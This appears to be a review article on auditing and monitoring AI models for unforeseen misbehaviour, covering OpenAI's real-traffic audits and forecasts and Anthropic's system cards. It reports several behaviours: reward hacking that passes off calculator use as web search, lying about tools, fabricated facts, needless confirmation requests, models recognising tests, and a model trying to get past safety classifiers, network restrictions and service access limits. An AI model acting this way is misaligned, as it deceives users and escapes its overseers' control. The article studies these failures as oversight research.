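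Williams and colleagues credit their audit with finding one new behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI wasn't tracking this when it released the model. The researchers later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 responses and concluded that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. They call it a form of reward hacking (earning reward in a way that developers didn't intend), but they don't trace it to a particular reward.

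The finding is encouraging, but it is retrospective and concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. The researchers call it limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. They also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and found no new type of misbehaviour. If the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times in such a sample, a new type of misbehaviour is unlikely to occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 responses. That assumption has been tested only on calculator hacking.

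Goblins are absent from these results, although GPT-5.4 was the model that made them hard to ignore. The audit may have missed them, or it may have found them and reasonably not counted them as misbehaviour. Either way, an open-ended search for misalignment is narrower than a search for everything that training has changed, and somebody still has to define what is worth reporting.

Adding a behaviour to the list also didn't make it easy to forecast. The table gives rates per 100,000 responses for five of the 20 categories.

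| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, but calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. To check this, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, with the model and the users' messages unchanged, and compared the results with real traffic. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without the remaining differences.

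Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They were more useful when behaviour changed a lot. Over three releases, rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got 7 right. Three of its six errors involved extremism, where its prompts produced no violations from any model and so couldn't reveal a change.

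Real conversations are also less likely than written scenarios to look like tests to a model. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of each group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could score well on every listed behaviour and still misbehave in those ways in ordinary use.

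Outsiders can't normally sample ChatGPT's traffic, so the researchers also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. An independent auditor could therefore use public data to get a rough idea of which problems are common.

Both search only a sample, so they can miss rare behaviours. The simulation also can't cover uses that the previous model didn't have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that internal use of a model for long tasks revealed failures the company's existing evaluations had missed, and concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

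### Fixed scores and open-ended checks in system cards

A system card is a company's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's recent cards prominently feature an automated behavioural audit, which, like Petri, scores simulated interactions on pre-defined measures. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, got the best scores of any model so far on this audit. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that the audit covered roughly 2,000 scenarios.

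The list of scenarios grows as models do unexpected things. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, while acknowledging that the testing still has limits. OpenAI followed much the same process when it added sycophancy tests after the GPT-4o update. Somebody notices a behaviour, and the developer then tests later models for it. Such tests make it less likely that an old problem will return unnoticed, but they don't help catch a new behaviour in the first model that shows it.

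Anthropic also uses sources that don't depend on its scenarios. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the previous model in the series, combines the audit with informal reports from staff who tried the model, monitoring of the model's use inside the company and a review of its training data. The audit itself includes a section on "other concerning or surprising behavior" that the model shows on its own initiative. Evaluators can use this section to record behaviour that fits no other category, provided they find it surprising.

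Monitoring found that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Monitoring can catch behaviour this rare because it covers so many responses, including some in situations no scenario designer thought of.

Better audit scores on known behaviours don't always remove the doubt that incidents raise about unknown ones. In July 2026, Opus 5 had Anthropic's best audit results up to then, and the company rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low". On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for catastrophic harm to "low" because disclosures about how the company's models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had increased uncertainty. Three weeks later, Opus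 5.5 set a new record on the audit, but its *System Card* (2026) kept the rating at "low".

Anthropic now makes separate claims about misalignment it has found and misalignment it may have missed. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company argues that unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

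Reading more transcripts helps less if all the readers overlook the same things. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Outside testers partly address this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5, and Anthropic had METR and Frontier Design test Opus 5.5 before its release.
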